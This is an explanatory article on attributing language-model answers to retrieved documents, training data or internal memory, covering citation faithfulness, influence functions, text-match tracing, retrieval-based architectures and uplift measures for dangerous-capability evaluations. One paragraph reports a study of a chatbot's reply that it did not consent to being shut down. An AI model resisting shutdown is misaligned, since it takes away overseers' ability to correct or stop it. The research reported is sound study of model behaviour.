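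$$\phi_D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[U(D) - U(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[U(D,W) - U(W)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The weights also get half the credit. Removing one source at a time would give both zero, a failure that *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes for teams of AI agents that all give the same answer. An equal split may be a fair way to pay publishers, but it comes from the rule's symmetry and would be the same if the model had never used the document.

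"The source" can also mean the route the computation took inside the model. Only evidence from hidden states bears on this, and it might not identify a single route. According to Boer and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that information from the documents and information from the weights pass through largely separate parts of the network, and that their signals add up from layer to layer. If both signals support "three years", the answer may have come from both the documents and the weights.

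A zero score for every document is therefore ambiguous. The model may have recalled the answer, made it up, or read it in a document that contained nothing new to it. If Google reran the dolphin question without the retrieved pages and the answer still mentioned the pool, that would show that the model didn't need the pages to produce that detail, but not whether it had recalled the detail or made it up.

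### What a citation shows

Many products put a numbered link after each statement, but the linked page may support the statement without being where the model got it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. A model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany could write that from memory and then look for a document that agrees. The citation would be correct but unfaithful, and it would look the same as a faithful one.

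To test for this, they copied short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model designed for retrieval, into other documents and ran the questions again. The model cited the altered document for the phrase in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but the model had previously ignored it. The experiment had no control measuring how often the model would have cited the same documents without the added phrase.

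*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a control on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, the model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that sentence, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the documents.

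Citations moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the cited sentences on three Wikipedia-based question sets, but for only 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words, the rate was zero. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. The model had cited all of these before the change and cited 79–90% of them after it, so the high rate does not show that the change caused the citations.

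Khan and Bhuyan's main result is that four misplaced words could move a citation about one time in seven. They describe this as the rate of unfaithful citations, but the rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower. They also admit that a model told to answer only from the passages might reasonably cite a passage that now contains its words.

Training a model to search and answer well didn't solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents built from the same model and trained mainly with rewards for correct final answers. Two were about as easy to mislead as the original model, and the third was slightly worse on one set of questions. The agents couldn't run their own searches in this test, which may have affected how they cited.

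In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for what makes it start a citation. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and swapped hidden states between the runs. Whether the model started a citation depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The hidden state at the answer was not among the strongest influences. Amplifying the components involved restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. In this model, at least, citing seems partly separate from answering.

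A correct citation is still useful to a reader who only wants to know whether a statement is true, but it is less useful for predicting what will happen when the document changes. If the kettle chatbot recalls "three years" from training and cites the manual, its citation will be correct until the company shortens the warranty to two.

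## Can an answer be traced to the training documents behind it?

If the kettle chatbot recalls "three years" from its weights, it presumably learned the figure from documents in its training corpus. Researchers call the search for those documents training-data attribution. The obvious test is to remove a document and see whether the answer changes. This worked for the context, but doing it for a training document requires training the model again.

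Write θ for the weights of a model trained on the whole corpus, and $\theta_{-z}$ for those of a model trained on everything except document z. The effect of z on the answer to a query q is then

$$L(q, \theta_{-z}) - L(q, \theta)$$

where L is the model's loss on the answer. If the difference is large and positive, the answer would have been much less likely without the document.

Even retraining a model once without a document isn't enough to measure that document's effect. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the documents, so two models trained on the same corpus differ slightly, and this difference can hide the effect of a single document. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of just 50 of the 1,024 passages in its dataset on GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. For each of 50 sets of random choices, it trained the model once on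 all the data and 50 more times, each with a different one of those 50 passages missing.

### The influence function

Statisticians have had a shortcut since the 1970s, called the influence function, which estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive it by asking how the best weights would shift if one document counted slightly more or less than the others. For a corpus of N documents, the estimated change in the loss on the answer when z is removed is

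$$\Delta L(q) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient, ∇L(z), is the rate at which the loss on document z rises as each weight increases. Training on z moved the weights in the opposite direction, so without z they would move back along this gradient.

How far the weights would move if z were removed also depends on the rest of the corpus. The Hessian, H, accounts for this. It is a table of numbers describing how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Removing z hardly moves the weights in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving them would raise the loss on the other documents, but it can move them a long way in directions where the loss is flat. Multiplying z's push on the weights by the inverse of H gives an estimate of how they would move.

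Finally, the query gradient, ∇L(q), converts that movement into a change in the loss on the answer. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely, and a negative result means it made the answer less likely.

For example, suppose a toy model has a single weight and has to predict one number. Its training examples are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8, and its loss on each is half the squared error, so the best weight is the average, 4. The gradient for the last example is 4 − 8 = −4, the curvature is 1 and N is 5, so the formula predicts that removing the 8 would move the weight by −4/5, to 3.2. Retraining on the other four examples gives 3, so the estimate is slightly off, but the error would be negligible with thousands of examples.

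### Assumptions that large models break

The toy model has one best weight, and training finds it exactly. In a language model, many different settings of the weights fit the corpus about equally well, so retraining from scratch may produce very different weights. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Under these conditions H may have no usable inverse, so researchers add a constant to it, a step known as damping. Damping also penalises large changes to the weights.

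*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared the formula with actual retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, but poorly for neural networks. Most of the gap came from the three problems just described. Treating the change as a straight line and solving the equations approximately caused errors that were usually at least ten times smaller.

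They concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, which is how the model would change if it no longer fit one document but its other predictions stayed close to what they were. This estimate is useful for finding mislabelled examples, and in one respect it is better than retraining, which also picks up the effect of training for longer. But it does not show what the model would have been like if it had never been trained on the document. A document that helped form a general ability early in training could have a large effect on the final model but a small influence score. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss such effects.

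Another family of methods follows the training run step by step, so it doesn't need to assume that training finished. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods assume a simple rule for updating the weights, while developers almost always use a more complicated one, AdamW. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate, which makes the smallest weight updates. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the corrected figure ranged from 0.67 with small updates down to 0.28 with larger ones. The "true effect" is also a modest target, because it was measured by skipping an example at one step and replaying the rest of the run exactly.

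### TRAK, EK-FAC, TrackStar and a word count

For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so nobody computes it. The main methods replace it with something smaller. *TRAK* (2023) introduced one of these methods, and Grosse and colleagues applied another, EK-FAC, to models with up to 52 billion weights. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a third, TrackStar. Researchers usually compare these methods with BM25, a search formula from the 1990s that doesn't use the model.

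| Method | How it scores a training document |
|---|---|
| TRAK | Compresses the gradients at random into shorter lists and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients |
| EK-FAC | Treats the model's layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller tables |
| TrackStar | Also compresses the gradients, but scales them all to the same length and plays down what the test questions have in common |
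| BM25 | Counts the words a document shares with the question and answer, giving rare words more weight |

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to study a chatbot's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about church history and Israeli politics. For the largest model, the most influential passages included a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal is about to lose its crew. Grosse and colleagues also found that a passage's influence fell almost to zero if it mentioned the answer before the subject of the question, which fits the reversal curse.

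### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

Someone who asks where an answer came from may want a document that supports it or a document that caused it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution. One document can do both, but Chang and colleagues found that the documents that support an answer are often not the ones that caused it.

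They trained a model with 8 billion weights on a public corpus of 160 billion tokens, divided into 365 million passages. They searched every passage with each method for about 5,400 facts. They measured support by checking whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact. To measure influence, they gave the finished model one more training step on a passage and recorded how much more likely the right answer became.

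| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Search by similar meaning | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The passages TrackStar picked out help explain the difference. For the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, it was about a different man called Alemayehu. A model may learn from such passages which answers are likely for a certain kind of name or question, and can then guess correctly. Other passages were irrelevant, such as the top one for Cadillac's home city, which advertised a podcast about comics.

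The influence test favours TrackStar, though. A single training step moves the weights along the passage's gradient, so its effect on the answer depends roughly on how well that gradient matches the answer's gradient, which is nearly what TrackStar calculates. The test also measures how one more training step on the passage would change the finished model. If the model thoroughly learned a fact much earlier in training, another step on the document it learned from may have little effect.

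Results from this kind of test also vary with the set-up. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model towards its own output and, separately, away from it. They then look for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two versions. On a small model trained on Wikipedia, one training step on BM25's top passage changed the output's probability by 159% on average, compared with 134% for their own method and 4% for a version of TrackStar. When they retrained models without each method's top-ranked passages, removing their own method's choices raised the loss most, but this check used only four generated texts.

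In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to rank 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They studied 40 factual and 40 mathematical answers per model. For 55% of the smaller model's factual questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents, compared with 30% for the larger model. The larger model's questions were more obscure, which may explain the lower figure.

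For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though some of the intermediate answers were elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The influential documents tended to show a method. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 documents for the larger model always included code or a formula for calculating slopes. The same documents tended to influence slope questions with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a procedure from many documents and were not looking up answers. They searched only a sample of the corpus, so they may have missed rare documents that contained the answers, but they give good reasons to doubt that this explains the result.

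### Removing a property and looking for it

All these studies lack an independent record of which documents taught the model something. Sindlinger and colleagues created one by training pairs of models, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus with sentences containing a chosen property removed. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked whether influence functions traced them to the removed sentences. They used GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

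For grammar, the results depended on the construction. Up to 86% of the top ten sentences were correct matches for the use of words like "few" after "there are", but only up to 30% were for agreement between words like "boy" and "himself". BM25 found the agreement sentences perfectly, because matching the word "himself" was enough.

Facts were harder. At best, 35% of the top ten sentences named both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, and 26% did for one trained on Wikipedia. This scoring is a little harsh, because the researchers had also removed many sentences that named only one half, and finding those didn't count as a success. With K-FAC, a method closely related to EK-FAC, two thirds of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model named only one half, and more than a fifth were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October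 23." Scaling all gradients to the same length, as TrackStar does, probably gives very short texts too much weight.

A larger problem is that retraining without the supporting sentences reduced accuracy on facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points, from 20.5% to 17.3% in the Wikipedia model. Earlier retraining studies also found that models could often still answer after losing the documents that stated a fact. If a model can answer without those documents, they were not necessary, and an influence function that ranks them low might be right. Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only the facts that the second model had failed to learn, 261 for Wikipedia. They trained each model only once, so some of those failures were probably due to chance.

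### Fifty documents with the same fact

Repetition causes a different problem. Suppose fifty documents in the corpus state that the kettle has a three-year warranty, and that after training on n of them a model gives the right answer with probability n/(n + 1). The formula is invented, but its shape is reasonable, since the first few documents raise the probability most and later ones add less. Removing any one of the fifty lowers the probability from 98.04% to 98.00%, a change too small to detect amid the randomness of training.

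Removing all fifty documents would cause a drop of 98 points. Their separate effects add up to only 2 points, so summing individual document scores would miss almost all of the group's effect. Matlin and colleagues make the general point that a group's effect does not equal the sum of its documents' scores. The Shapley value would divide the 98 points equally, about 2 per document, but computing it exactly would require retraining on every possible subset of the documents.

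Developers remove many duplicates before training, but this helps only with copies that share the same wording. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), texts that mean the same thing in different words push the weights in the same direction once a model is capable enough. Larger corpora also contain more such texts. Answers from the most capable models are therefore likely to be harder to trace.

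In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repetition with invented facts. They further trained Qwen3.5-4B, a finished model with 4 billion weights, on documents about made-up functions that each return a constant value. No earlier training could have taught the model these facts. They then asked about each function in a format that none of its documents used. For a function described in N documents, they recorded how many of those documents appeared in the top N of a method's ranking, a measure called recall.

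TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with fifty, not far above the 0.02 expected from a random ranking. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45. When the researchers added irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions, TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout, but the functions had unique names, which made the right documents easy to find. It would do worse with a fact about a common name.

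Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the way these methods combine tokens. Only a few tokens in a document express the fact, and averaging over the whole document drowns them out. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1 - p)\, \nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where the log-odds loss is −ln(p/(1 − p)). A token that the model predicts with 98% probability has its gradient multiplied by 0.02, while one at 50% has it multiplied by 0.5. The better a model has learned a fact, the less the tokens that state it count. Repetition probably makes the model more certain of those tokens, which would explain part of the fall.

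The remedy was to use the log-odds loss and average only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. These changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points for six methods that use the usual loss by default, including EK-FAC and TrackStar but not TRAK. Changing the loss alone moved one relevant document from 1,499th out of 1,500 to 12th.

These gains show that the methods got better at finding the documents that taught a fact, but they don't show that any one of fifty such documents was necessary. A second experiment is more informative about causes because it removed documents in groups. It used a benchmark described in *TRAK*, in which researchers train a model further on summaries of Wikipedia articles and keep only the facts that it gets right after this training but not before. Yu and colleagues deleted the documents that each method ranked highest and repeated the training.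 When they deleted the most documents, accuracy fell by 8% with ordinary TRAK and by 40% with the log-odds version. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the fall from 30% to 46%. Choosing the top tokens made little difference here, so its benefit may depend on the kind of document.

Both experiments used further training on a modest set of documents, and the answers about invented facts were one token long. Finding the source of a paragraph among trillions of tokens is much harder.

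### What a text match shows

A simpler approach is to search the training corpus for the answer's words, without trying to establish what caused the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest model, it searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about four and a half seconds per answer.

The tool is fast because it searches a list sorted in advance. The list holds, in dictionary order, the strings of text that start at every position in the corpus and run on from there. To find the longest match for a phrase, the tool looks up where the phrase would belong in the list and examines the two neighbouring entries. It repeats this from each token of the answer, keeps the matches that are long or contain unusual words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. BM25 then ranks the documents.

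When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found that phrase in the training data and displayed pages that contained it. Such a match proves that the words were in the corpus, which no influence score can do. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. The model might have written the same sentence without any one of them, and a page can repeat an error. In another example, the model's calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10 appeared word for word in its training data, but a model that had learned the formula could have worked this out without seeing that text.

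The lack of a match is also weak evidence, because a paraphrase can state a fact without sharing a long phrase. The same is true of code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which renaming the variables broke long matches into short pieces that many programs share, so the true source no longer ranked first. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below the paper's proposed method.

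### Closed models

Outsiders can do very little of this tracing with a commercial model. Text matching and BM25 need the training corpus, which most developers keep private. Influence functions also need the model's weights to compute gradients, which a product that returns only text does not reveal. Methods that follow a training run need a record of that run as well. Being able to download a model's weights removes only some of these obstacles if the developer has not released the corpus.

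Most of the large studies therefore come from researchers with unusual access. Ruis and colleagues worked with Cohere's private models and data, and many of Grosse's coauthors were at Anthropic. Chang and colleagues at Google trained their own model on a public corpus. Academic researchers mostly use small models or the few models whose developers publish everything.

Even with access to the data, tracing an answer would take a lot of storage and computing. Chang and colleagues' compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. At the same size per document, those for OLMo's corpus would take up about 750 terabytes. Ruis and colleagues estimate that ranking their model's whole corpus for one question would take about as much computing as training the model, so they used a sample. They and Grosse's team also left out the later training on conversations and ratings, which shapes much of what a chatbot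 writes.

An outsider can still search the public web for a text that resembles the answer, or try to extract the text from the model. A search can show that a document was available before training. A successful extraction can show that the weights hold the document's wording, if it is checked against similar texts the model could not have seen. Neither method identifies which copy the model learned from. If Gemini had recalled Kozsó's plan from its weights, even Google might have been unable to determine which of the old newspaper reports or television transcripts it had learned the plan from, since removing any one of them from the training data might not have changed the answer.

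## Can factual knowledge be kept outside the weights by design?

Answers are hard to trace to training documents partly because training spreads each fact across many weights. A developer could try to avoid this by building a model that looks facts up instead of storing them. If the kettle chatbot had to fetch "three years" from a database every time, anyone with access could see which entry it used, and editing the entry would change the answer.

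Researchers have combined training with retrieval since at least 2020, as Singh, Yu and colleagues recount in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026). REALM learned to search a corpus while it learned to fill gaps in text. Nearest-neighbour language models search a stored corpus for contexts similar to the current one and shift their predictions towards the tokens that followed. RETRO (2022) feeds similar passages into the network's layers, and with a large enough corpus it matched bigger models. But according to *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), most such methods leave the knowledge in the weights largely intact.

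### Training a model to look facts up

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, changed the training itself. They want the weights to hold general knowledge, such as that everyone has a mother and a place of birth, and a database to hold specifics, such as that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio. They build these systems, now called limited-memory language models, as follows:

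1. GPT-4o marks the specific facts in 1,000 documents. Each fact has an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birthplace, Ajaccio.
2. A smaller model learns from these examples and marks the whole training corpus. About 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia produced 54.6 million database entries.
3. Software inserts a lookup into the training text before each marked fact. The lookup contains a query and the value that the database returns.
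4. The new model trains on this text in the usual way, except that the loss leaves out the returned values.
5. In use, the finished model writes a query whenever it reaches a point where a fact belongs. A search program finds the closest entry and inserts its value into the context, and the model carries on writing.

The fourth step changes the ordinary training loss to

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t \notin M} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

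where M is the set of positions that the returned values occupy. Training therefore never pushes the model to predict "Ajaccio" before the database supplies it. The word appears again in the sentence itself, where the loss does count it, but by then the model can copy it from the context. If copying gives the word a probability of 98%, the loss is only 0.02, so storing the fact would bring almost no further benefit.

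This design can store only facts that fit the form of entity, relation and value. The July 2026 version, Co-LMLM, accepts any short piece of text as a value. The model now outputs a single marker instead of writing its query in words, and the search program uses the hidden state at that marker as the query. Each stored fact's key is also a hidden state, computed where the fact appeared in the corpus, and the search returns the fact with the closest key.

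For this to work, the hidden state before a fact has to represent what information is missing. Feldman and colleagues had a small model write a question for every marked fact, and added a second loss to the training:

$$-\ln \frac{e^{f \cdot q/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{f \cdot q_k/\tau}}$$

Here f is the hidden state at the marker, q is the hidden state at the end of the matching question, and the $q_k$ are the corresponding hidden states for all the questions in the batch. The product f·q is large when f and q are similar, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates near matches. The loss is small only if f is much more similar to q than to the other $q_k$. A second term compares each question with the markers in the same way.

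### How much stays in the weights

Feldman and colleagues compared models with 360 million weights, all trained on Wikipedia. The first three columns below give the percentage of correct answers on general trivia questions, questions about obscure subjects, and sentences with a missing fact to fill in. The fourth gives the percentage of statements in generated biographies that a reference source supported. The last gives the average score on five tests of everyday reasoning and language understanding, where guessing would average 30.7%.

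| Model | Trivia | Obscure subjects | Missing facts | Biographies | Language ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 7.5 | 16.2 | 46.3 | 10.0 | 41.8 |
| Written queries | 15.6 | 26.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 | 42.1 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 47.4 | 34.2 | 40.6 |
| Co-LMLM, store switched off | 6.0 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 18.7 | not reported |

Looking facts up did little or no harm to language ability. In a second pair of models, trained on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages, the ordinary model averaged 55.0% on the language tests and Co-LMLM averaged 55.1%.

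Co-LMLM's gains in accuracy are less surprising given that the ordinary web-trained model had to answer without looking anything up. When Feldman and colleagues gave that model standard retrieval, it beat Co-LMLM on trivia (42.5% to 36.9%) and missing facts (86.4% to 54.5%), but lost on obscure subjects (33.9% to 50.6%). Co-LMLM with standard retrieval added did at least as well on all three as Co-LMLM alone or the ordinary model with retrieval.

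The large drop with the store switched off mainly shows that the model uses its store, though Feldman and colleagues take it as evidence that the facts moved out of the weights. Comparing the last row of the table with the first better shows what training kept out of the weights. On trivia and obscure subjects, Co-LMLM without its store did almost as well as a model trained to memorise everything. It did clearly worse on missing facts, and the web-trained version answered only about half as many trivia questions correctly as its ordinary counterpart (9.2% against 18.6%). Some correct answers may be guesses, and switching off the store puts the model in a situation it never met in training. Still, training seems to have kept out some of what an ordinary model stores, but far from all of it. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that some facts stay in their models' weights.

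One likely cause is that the software that marks facts misses some of them. In a check of 25 documents, it missed 19 out of 723. At that rate, a fact stated 1,000 times in the corpus would go unmarked about 26 times, and the model would train on those statements as ordinary text.

### Deleting an entry

Feldman and colleagues tested deletion on a standard set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. They added the authors' biographies to the store, trained Co-LMLM further on the questions, and then deleted the entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test could not distinguish the model's behaviour on the deleted material from that of a model trained without it, and the model retained its performance on everything else. By contrast, a method that removes knowledge by changing an ordinary model's weights damaged that model's other knowledge.

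Invented authors are an easy case for deletion because nothing else in the store mentions them. The largest store that Feldman and colleagues built has 2.2 billion entries, mostly from web pages, and must contain many well-known facts in hundreds of versions. Deleting such a fact would mean finding every version. Even then, the fact may remain in the weights, which Co-LMLM falls back on when no entry is close enough to the query.

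### When retrieval replaces training

Limited-memory models divide information fact by fact. A developer could also divide the corpus, by training on some documents and keeping the rest for retrieval. Singh and colleagues studied this choice with OLMo 2 models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion weights. They trained the models on up to 100 billion tokens of web text and drew the retrieval corpus from the same collection. For each question, the model received the five closest passages.

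Retrieval made the right answer more probable by an amount that roughly followed

$$\text{gain} = C\, N^{-\delta} \left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{-\zeta} \ln(1 + \eta R)$$

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the retrieval corpus. The other symbols are constants fitted to each test. For Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, δ was 0.60 and ζ was 0.26. A model with a tenth of the weights would therefore gain about four times as much from the same retrieval corpus, if both had the same amount of training per weight. Ten times more training per weight would cut the gain by almost half. Seven of the nine tests followed this pattern. The exceptions were two tests of commonsense and multi-step reasoning.

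The gain also levelled off quickly. A retrieval corpus with one token per model weight typically gave 91% of the largest improvement that Singh and colleagues observed.

They then worked out how much extra training would have given the same improvement. Suppose a model trained on 10 billion tokens, with a retrieval corpus of 1 billion, does as well as one trained on 14 billion tokens without retrieval. Each retrieval token has then replaced four training tokens. In the experiments, retrieval was a poor replacement for training until a model had been trained on about five tokens per weight. Beyond that point, each retrieval token replaced several training tokens.

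This is consistent with the finding that lightly trained models gain most from retrieval, because they gain even more from further training. A heavily trained model gains little from either, so it would need a lot more training to match even a small improvement from retrieval. By 3 billion weights, most of the improvement had disappeared. The comparison also counts only tokens and leaves out the work of searching for every question.

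Which models gained most from retrieval also depended on the measure. Small, lightly trained models gained most in the probability of the right answer, but larger, better-trained models gained most in accuracy on multiple-choice tests. A retrieved passage may make the wrong options more probable too, and larger models are perhaps better at telling the right option from the wrong ones.

Retrieval helps even when the model has already seen the retrieved text in training. For models with 728 million weights or more, retrieving passages from their own training corpus gave 72–92% as much improvement as retrieving unseen passages. This makes sense because a model's weights can store only a small part of its training text.

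### Removable modules and internal tables

The designs described so far store knowledge as text outside the model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the boundary inside the weights, with a separate set of weights for each collection of training text. Its model is a mixture of experts, which has several alternative feed-forward layers at each level, called experts, and a router that chooses which ones process each token. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues started from a model with 7 billion weights trained on public text. For each of seven other collections, including news, code and Reddit posts, they copied the model's feed-forward layers and trained the copy on that collection alone, keeping the rest of the model fixed. They then joined all the copies into one model.

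Training on the news collection changed only the news expert and its entry in the router, so removing both undoes that training. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks hardly changed. Some facts from the news collection may still remain in the model, because it could have learned about the same events from Reddit.

An expert can also memorize some of its training text. When given the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, the combined model reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly. The public model, which had not been trained on them, reproduced 0.1%.

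Engram, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a lookup table inside the network. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe a model that uses it at two of its 30 layers. A fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers, and the model fetches the lists of numbers in those rows. From them it computes two further lists, k and v, and updates its hidden state h. Leaving out some smaller operations, the update is

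$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where d is the length of the lists and σ gives a number between 0 and 1. If the row doesn't suit the context, α is close to zero and the table has little effect. It tends to be high at the end of set phrases such as "Princess of Wales". An ordinary model may need about six layers to get from the word "Wales" to Diana, and the table can save it some of that work.

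With the table switched off, the model kept 29–44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81–93% on reading comprehension. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table is the main store of the model's facts, though they warn that the model never trained without it.

A smaller experiment gives reason to take that warning seriously. In *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, Kocur (2026) added similar tables to models trained on Polish texts from before 1918 and quizzed them on historical facts. At 204 million weights, the model with tables got 21.8% right and an ordinary model got 23.0%, so the tables did not improve recall. Yet setting most of the tables to zero cut the first model's score to 5.4%. The facts might have moved into the tables, but zeroing the tables also changes the input to every layer, which could have disrupted the model's use of facts stored elsewhere.

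These designs have features of both weights and a corpus. DeepSeek's table resembles a corpus because the model uses a phrase to look up an entry, and a developer can keep the table in a computer's ordinary memory, apart from the main model. Storing a table of 100 billion numbers this way slowed two test models by less than 3%. But training sets those numbers, so they are weights by any usual definition. *TF-Engram* (2026) explains that RAG adds text to the context, while this kind of memory adds numbers directly to the hidden states. Nobody can read the length of the kettle's warranty from a row of the table, and unrelated phrases may share a row. A FlexOlmo expert is just as unreadable, although its owner can withdraw it as easily as a file.

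A closed-book test is therefore harder to define for such a model, because the model looks things up when the table is attached, but removing the table damages the model. The problem may soon be common, since *NGM* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among the models with similar tables.

### Can reasoning be separated from facts?

Many of these designs assume that a model could still reason if its facts were stored outside its weights. Co-LMLM's language scores support this, as does the reading comprehension that DeepSeek's model retained without its table. So do the small models that Cohen and colleagues trained on text without names, which recalled almost nothing yet reasoned well from information in the context.

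But these are modest tests. Co-LMLM has at most 360 million weights, and the version trained on Wikipedia scored only ten points above chance on language ability. None of the five tests requires a long argument.

DeepSeek's results also suggest that the table does more than store facts. Cheng and colleagues compared their model with one that had the same total number of weights and used the same computing per token, but had no table. The table raised the score on a trivia test by 1.9 points, from 48.8% to 50.7%, and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks by 5.0 points, from 50.9% to 55.9%. They think the early layers no longer have to recognise common phrases, which leaves more of the network for reasoning. They found that the hidden states at layer 5 of their model resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without a table. If they are right, the model's reasoning also depends on the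 table.

The FlexOlmo experts also mix skills with stored facts or text. The expert trained on mathematics scored 53% on two mathematics tests, compared with 8% for the public model. It had learned how to solve problems, so removing it would remove that skill along with any facts or text it had stored.

Names, dates and places are the easiest things to move out of the weights, because a sentence usually makes it obvious that one is needed. A model can still fail to look up the right one. When Feldman and colleagues asked who wrote the screenplay of the film *Mary's Ankle*, Co-LMLM looked up the year, the genre and the director, but not the writer. Other facts are useful mainly because they come to mind unprompted. A doctor who has forgotten that two drugs interact has no reason to look up the interaction, even with a good reference book on the desk.

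## What should a dangerous-capability evaluation count as the model's own?

Moving facts out of the weights doesn't make a system harmless if it can still look them up. This complicates dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, such as with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Suppose a chatbot answers a hazardous question correctly after a web search. The user might have found the same page without the chatbot, so it isn't obvious how much of the answer to count against the model.

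Testers have three measurements to choose from, and each supports a different claim:

- **Closed-book knowledge** is the model's score on a closed-book test. It estimates what the weights would give anyone who holds them.
- **Tool-assisted performance** is the score with search and other tools. It estimates what a deployed system can do.
- **Uplift** is how much more often people succeed with the model and the internet than with the internet alone:

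$$U = P(\text{success} \mid \text{model and internet}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{internet alone})$$

The three can point in different directions. Take an invented and harmless task, mending an old valve radio, and three models:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions answered correctly | 85% | 40% | 55% |
| Repair plans that an expert approves, with search | 70% | 90% | 65% |
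| Beginners who mend the radio with the internet alone | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Beginners who mend it with the internet and the model | 32% | 40% | 55% |
| Uplift | 2 points | 10 points | 25 points |

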